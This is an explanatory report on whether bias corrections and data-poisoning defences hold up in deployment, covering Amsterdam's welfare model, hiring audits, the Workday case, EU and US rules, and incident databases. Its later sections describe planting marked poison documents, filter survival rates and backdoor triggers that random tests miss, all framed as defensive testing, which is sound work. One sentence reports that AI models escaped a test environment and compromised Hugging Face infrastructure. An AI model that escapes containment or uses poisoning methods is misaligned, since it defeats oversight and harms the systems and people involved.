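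Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep people out of debt, because recipients have to repay benefits they should not have received. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

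The city took unusual care. It chose a type of model whose predictions staff can trace, gave the model 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postal code. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted Deloitte. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables but still opposed the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own public description in the Algorithm Register, one employee had to check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

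The city defined fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who should not have been flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives the original model's results on several measures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
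| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the last measure. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this data were recorded as worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, no model that wrongly flags anyone could equalise all four measures.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which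 few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers responded by reweighting the training records. Among applicants judged worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and they did the reverse among the remaining applicants. In a repeat test, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

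The developers corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the table's last measure widened, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. It calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, although better predictions can narrow several gaps at once. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that correcting for migration background would not ensure fairness to people who belong to more than one group, such as migrant women.

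### What the pilot showed

In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The run lasted from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

| | Tests on past applications | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged about equally often, after reweighting | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |
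| Sex | Men wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often |
| Finding cases worth investigating | More accurate than caseworkers | About the same as caseworkers |
| Number of investigations | Expected to fall | Rose |

The extra investigations have a likely explanation. More than half of the training records were cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half of the training cases were worth investigating and the model was well calibrated on them, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Suppose that only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, and that nothing else has changed. The odds for the same score are then:

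1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.096

That is a chance of about 9%, so the model would send many people for investigation on weak grounds. The true share of cases worth investigating may not be 7%, but the calculation shows how much a threshold can depend on the mix of cases in the training data. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would have solved this problem.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones in ways that made the correction too strong. The city also admitted that its label for a case worth investigating was open to interpretation, so some of the change may come from how staff judged the flagged cases. The pilot's results are consistent with both explanations.

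Chance could account for part of the gap between women and men. Suppose that 800 women and 800 men applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men. Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 195 women and 160 men, the ratio would be about the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time. Reports of a relative difference should therefore include the counts used to calculate it. Lighthouse Reports also compared eight pairs of groups, which makes it more likely that at least one pair would differ by chance.

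The pilot is good evidence that this version of Smart Check did not do what the city wanted, and that equal results on old applications did not guarantee equal results on new ones. It could not show whether the model was fairer than caseworkers judging the same applications. The MIT Technology Review article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which ruled out a direct comparison. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them, and reviewers who already know the model's label cannot give an independent judgment.

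Outsiders also have to trust the city's data. Privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual records, so they ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this arrangement was the first of its kind (*The Limits of Ethical AI*). The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the new ones led to the same conclusions.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. Team members had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

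The city then went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Dropping the model was defensible because it had brought no clear benefit to offset its errors, but this did not make the process fair. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as more even-handed than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. That description reflects the laboratory prediction and omits the result of the pilot.

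### Changing what a health-care algorithm predicts

A more encouraging case involves a US algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Among patients who scored at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

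The bias arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's future care as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

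When the researchers trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the Black share of the highest-risk patients rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in records of about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

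Hospitals were using the biased algorithm, but the 84% comes from applying the new score to past records. It does not measure how many more Black patients received extra care or whether their health improved. Smart Check had also looked fair at this stage, so the 84% is not evidence that the new score worked in use where Smart Check failed.

The health-care correction should still last longer than Amsterdam's reweighting because it removed a known cause of the bias. The reweighting offset the bias without correcting the judgements that the model had learned from. If the mix of patients changes, predicted illness will still reflect need better than predicted cost does. The new target is imperfect, though, because medical records miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor.

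The effect also depends on the doctors who use the score. Patients who scored too low for automatic selection could still join the programme if a doctor recommended them. Doctors' choices offset only a small part of the original bias, much less than a better prediction target would have. A hospital that adopts a corrected score therefore has to check who enters the programme as well as who scores high.

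### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required independent tests of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

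If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. When the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), an academic critique, uses theoretical examples and real recruitment data to show that this calculation can miss bias.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But the 20 highest scores belong to 18 men and two women. An employer who interviews only those 20 people will interview nine men for every woman, even though the published audit shows no difference between the groups.

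The rules also do not specify whether the auditor should test the software alone or the whole decision process, including the people who use it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A good result for the software may therefore reveal little about whom the employer hires. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems including data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups. They work for an auditing company and built software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in better audits.

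Few employers have published results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software, and employers have considerable freedom to decide that their software does not influence hiring enough for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to a particular company.

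Official enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency now has more money and staff, and the law firm WilmerHale's warning to businesses, *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities.

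Under the city's guidance, employers also don't have to act on the outcome of an audit, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other laws may give them a reason to act. In December 2025, New York State explicitly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent. If an employer publishes a low impact ratio and keeps using the same software, plaintiffs could cite the audit against it in court.

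An employer could compare the ratios in its annual audits from before and after a correction to see whether it worked, but a better ratio might not be due to the correction, because the applicants and vacancies may also have changed. For example, the company might have hired mostly engineers one year and mostly salespeople the next.

### The Workday case

New York's audits do not have to cover age or disability, both at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and being rejected each time, allegedly within hours in some cases. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the claim that Workday trains its AI on data on employers' existing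 workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this claim.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue over the software's effects. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in 2026 she also let applicants pursue a claim that the software screens people out by indirect signs such as employment gaps, which could affect people who have been ill. Workday replied that its tools consider only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups.

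In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring the case on behalf of everyone the tools had screened. They argue that the same screening design serves all of Workday's customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it replied that two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on and configure them.

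Workday also wants to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Judge Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. She has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

So far the dispute has produced few measurements. Workday says the plaintiffs' data does not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age. It also says the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Nobody can use records without ages to measure age bias or to show that a correction removed it.

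Workday points out that the plaintiffs' witnesses describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because employers reject most applicants with or without AI. Witnesses would report rejection and silence at both groups of employers even if a feature made rejection much more common for older people. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age at both groups, adjusted for the kinds of jobs they offer.

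The company's main defence is that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject. A biased ranking does less damage, and correcting it brings less benefit, if recruiters mostly ignore it. But if they open only the first page of results, the ranking may determine who gets an interview even though a person makes every decision. Records of which applications recruiters opened, and in what order, would help show how much the software influenced their decisions.

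## Measuring whether fixes hold up in deployment

Supporters and critics of technical fixes could settle much of their disagreement by agreeing on a test before anyone sees the results. For poisoning, the test would measure how much planted material gets through a working data pipeline. For bias and false answers, it would compare live decisions or answers with and without the fix. Each side would also have to say in advance which result would change its mind, because otherwise they could still disagree about whether almost any failure rate is low enough.

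### Planting harmless samples in a real pipeline

In a planted test, independent testers write perhaps 1,000 documents that imitate several kinds of poison but teach something harmless, such as an invented fact about an invented town. They mark each document so they can find it later. They then plant the documents in the developer's sources by the routes an attacker would use, including contractors' files and web pages whose owners have agreed to help, and record which layer of defence stops each one. Senior managers have to approve the test, but the people who run the filters should not know about it, just as NIST hid its test models from the TrojAI teams.

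Secrecy matters because a defender who knows the markers can search for them and pass the test without being any better at stopping real poison. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) planted markers in material that AI agents read. The best visible markers reached the model more than 60% of the time, even after another language model had extracted the text. The paper also tested a filter built with knowledge of the marking scheme. The filter let fewer markers through, but agents behind it solved only 9% of their hacking exercises, compared with 46% without it.

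Testers can also track poisoned text by marking it with invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) hid such characters in text and ran it through copies of common data-cleaning pipelines. All but one pipeline kept every character, and the exception removed only seven types. However, some pipelines may discard marked text because the marks lower its quality score. Testers should therefore put the same marks in ordinary documents. If the filters discard marked poison no more often than marked ordinary text, they are not detecting the poison.

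*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes marks that let a document's owner test whether a model was trained on that document, with a false positive rate fixed in advance. Detection AUC stayed above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. Testers could use such marks to check a developer's claim that rewriting the data had removed the planted text.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) comes close to a planted test. It tracked the output of tools that protesters use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. The researchers reproduced the filters behind FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found that the filters kept 3.0% of archived maze pages. Two of the crawls used for FineWeb had captured 36 maze pages. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents from those crawls in the published dataset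 and found one maze page. That fits the prediction of about 1.1 pages (36 × 0.03), but one page in 36 is also compatible with a true survival rate between about 0.1% and 15%.

Code from the Poison Fountain project survived filtering far more often than the maze pages did. The filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, kept 93.6% of it, although 66.5% of the code the researchers audited had defects. The filters did not separate defective material from clean material of the same kind, so the maze pages' low survival rate is not evidence that the filters recognised poison. A commercial developer might do better, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, but outsiders cannot tell without testing that developer's pipeline.

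### How much three layers stop

Planting poisoned documents in the data can show how independently the layers of defense fail. If three layers each miss 20% of 1,000 planted documents, about 8 (0.2³, or 0.8%) would pass all three if the failures were independent, compared with 200 (20%) if all three missed the same documents. A test of this size would easily tell the two cases apart.

Real pipelines probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a tenth of the samples are fluent, on-topic texts that get past every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 20% overall if it misses one in nine of the others. The share that passes all three is then:

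0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1%

This is more than 12 times the figure for independent layers, although each layer's own score is unchanged. A supplier's test results for single layers therefore cannot show how well the layers work together.

Testers need to run every layer on every sample to measure how much the layers' weaknesses overlap, because in normal operation a later layer receives only what the earlier ones let through. If a layer stops 80% of all samples but only 30% of those that got past the layer before it, the two share a weakness, and the developer would gain more from replacing one of them than from adding another of the same kind.

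The pass mark should depend on how many poisoned documents an attacker could plant. If an attacker could plant 10,000 and needs 250 to get through, as in the simplest backdoor experiments, the pipeline would have to let through less than 2.5%. At 0.8%, 80 documents get through and the attack fails, but at 10.1%, about 1,010 do. The pass mark for dangerous behaviour is much less certain.

Supporters of layered defences would have to moderate their claims if the combined rate stayed above the pass mark, or rose above it after testers studied the first results and rewrote their samples. Critics would have to moderate theirs if several developers kept the combined rate below the pass mark year after year, against testers who adapted, without discarding much good data.

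### Comparing decisions with and without a bias fix

In a before-and-after comparison, the applicants may have changed as well as the system. The operator can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each new case to the corrected system or the existing process, which tends to even out other differences between the two sets of cases. Amsterdam's pilot had no such comparison.

A trial of this kind has to be large. Suppose an operator flags about one in five people who have done nothing wrong, and wants to know whether a correction narrows the gap in that rate between two groups by 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the operator needs about 2,000 such people from each group in each half of the trial, or 8,000 in all. Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, far fewer than this.

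Some people will object to randomly assigning users to one of two systems. The objection is strong if the operator already knows that one system discriminates, but weaker if nobody knows which is fairer, since the alternative is to put everyone through a system that might be the worse one.

If everyone in an office has to use the same system, the organisation can introduce the correction in stages instead, choosing the order of the offices at random. With 20 offices and five starting each quarter, the organisation can compare ten offices that have the correction with ten that do not in the second quarter. A recession or a new benefit rule would affect both groups. But cases within an office resemble one another, so randomising by office provides less information than randomising the same number of cases individually, and the comparison ends when the last office switches.

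Outside auditors can repeat tests with matched applications every time the supplier changes the model, without the operator's records. These tests show how the software treats invented people, but not what a recruiter does with the result. Auditors need new applications each time, because a supplier could learn to recognise the old ones.

A new defence against false answers is easier to test because a chatbot can answer the same question with and without it. An operator can take a random sample of users' questions, run each through both versions, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. A random sample also reflects how often people ask each question, which published chatbot audits do not. Outsiders would still need to check how the operator drew the sample, since the operator could leave out subjects on which its chatbot does badly.

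A bias correction has failed if the gap between groups returns within a year, moves to a group the correction did not cover, or closes only because decisions got worse for everyone. If corrections kept gaps small in several organisations while applicants and vacancies changed, the claim that laboratory results do not carry over to live use would be much harder to defend.

### Rejected applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

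All these comparisons require knowing which decisions were wrong, and for rejected people that is often unknown. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

The missing outcomes can leave a fairness measure almost undetermined. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from one group, approves 600 and gets repaid by 540. Of the 400 people it turned down, anywhere from none to all might have repaid. The lender could therefore have wrongly rejected anywhere from zero to 43% of the good payers (400 / 940). Its borrowers in two groups could have identical default rates even if it turned away many more good payers in one group.

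The most direct remedy is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. If the lender approved 40 of the 400 and 24 of them repaid, it could estimate that about 240 of the 400 would have done so. The share of good payers it wrongly rejected would be:

240 / (540 + 240) ≈ 31%

With only 40 loans, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 35%, but that range is far narrower than zero to 43%. Getting this estimate costs the lender 16 unpaid loans. A lender could save money by approving only people who just missed the threshold, but it would then learn little about those who scored much lower.

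Tracking how rejected applicants do elsewhere is cheaper. With their permission, a lender could check whether they repaid loans from other companies, and an employer could ask a year later whether they had found similar work. But the applicants who got loans or jobs elsewhere are not a random sample of those rejected, because another company chose them and may have used the same software.

Welfare investigators learn the truth about the people they investigate but little about everyone else. Checking a small random sample of unflagged applications would show how many cases the system misses and whether it misses more in some groups than in others.

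### What a run without failures proves

If testers run 3,000 randomly chosen cases through a system and find no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05), using the same calculation as for the scanner's 13 clean models. A rate of 0.1% would still produce 10,000 failures in ten million decisions, so a service on that scale could harm thousands of people even after a test that found no failures.

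The limit also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If 90 of the 3,000 cases involve people from a small minority, the test rules out failure rates above about 3% for that minority, rather than above 0.1%. An operator that wants the same assurance for each group has to test 3,000 cases from each.

Even a huge random test is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion. The chance that 3,000 random prompts include it is about 0.0003%. The system may fail on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary prompts, as calculated, and still fail on every prompt in which an attacker types the phrase. The testers would learn more by planting their own backdoors and counting how many the defences detect. Reese and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring after release.

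An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence, because a rejected applicant sees only their own decision and cannot compare it with decisions about other people. A biased system may therefore run for years without the people it harms knowing they have grounds to complain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Law could supply some of the missing evidence by making companies test their systems and report failures. The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duties, most of which apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. Article 10 requires providers to look for harmful biases in their data and correct them. Article 15 explicitly covers data poisoning, requiring measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data.

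Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review says stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that buys hiring software in 2027 might therefore never come under these rules if the software isn't significantly redesigned.

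Providers must also monitor their systems after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73), but it is less clear when these duties start. The consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives a general start date of 2 August 2026 and defers only the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* interprets this to mean that monitoring and reporting already apply to AI in some regulated products. But a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until the rules that classify its system as high-risk apply, so few reports are likely before the end of 2027.

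Once the reporting duty applies, a provider has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the cause. In a poisoning case, retraining the model could destroy the evidence.

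Discrimination can count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, but ordinary bias probably will not. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that under the European Commission's draft guidance, only serious violations of rights that affect many people are reportable, with examples from hiring, credit and biometrics. The AI system can be an indirect cause, as when a bank refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Because one refused loan reveals little about bias, a provider would usually discover widespread discrimination by comparing groups. The reports will therefore depend on how thoroughly providers monitor their systems.

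The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. Spain's AI regulator has already issued a guide, which recommends performance indicators, automatic alerts and regular accuracy tests, according to Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. Accuracy tests can show that training data is out of date, but they would miss a backdoor and would show bias only if the provider broke the results down by group.

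The 2026 regulation makes that breakdown easier by letting more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do this. The permission now also covers organisations that use those systems, and it applies to other AI systems too. These organisations may not pass the data to anyone else, so an outside auditor might have to ask the operator to run the calculations, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The regulation allows but does not require such checks for systems that are not high-risk.

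Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but they warn that similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

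### State laws in the United States

The main US state laws on AI incidents have a much narrower aim. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of frontier developers. The laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and requires reports within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

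Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Such an audit could include a planted test of the developer's data pipeline if the auditor asked for one.

The reporting rules of all three states don't cover biased hiring tools. They also don't cover most poisoning, because someone who posts text on a public website has not broken into anything. New York City's audits cover bias, but only in hiring tools.

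| Rule | Start date | Ordinary bias | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on data and security | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Covered in high-risk systems | Covered in high-risk systems |
| EU reports on high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper | Only if serious and widespread, under draft guidance | Only if it causes a serious incident |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Not covered | Only through catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control |
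| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not covered | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Not covered | Similar to California |
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Sex, race and ethnicity in hiring | Not covered |

The public may see little of what companies report. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities and no one is required to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws, they add, do not require public disclosure either. A regulator could still publish totals, preferably with the number of decisions each system made, so outsiders could calculate a failure rate.

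### What incident databases record and miss

Until official reports are available, the main public records are databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both mostly collect news articles and group those about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps before a harm appears in such a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within its scope. If half of the remaining cases dropped out at each step, one in 64 would appear in the database.

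Incident databases miss some harms more often than others. A shocking answer from a famous American chatbot has a good chance of being recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue and no journalist investigates, so the company may eventually replace the model without anyone having named the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, also warns that databases undercount harms that build up slowly. Databases can also count one problem several times by recording related events separately.

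A rise in recorded incidents is hard to interpret because the count depends on how often systems cause harm, how much people use them, and how much journalists cover them. If recorded failures double while use quadruples, and reporting stays the same, the failure rate has halved. Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) studied 1,901 incidents and found more linked to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. That may reflect how many people use and write about ChatGPT as much as how often it fails.

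A single entry can also change a total greatly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of the increase probably came from three entries about large numbers of people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers treat such counts as a minimum and combine them with surveys and usage figures to estimate the real total.

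Poisoning is especially hard to find in these records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases lack activity logs and details of the systems involved, so a reader usually cannot tell whether a false answer came from poisoned data or ordinary model error. According to Mengesha and colleagues, failed attacks go unreported, so the databases also cannot show how many attacks a filter has stopped. Developers have some of this information in their logs, and a regulator comparing defences would have to ask them for it.
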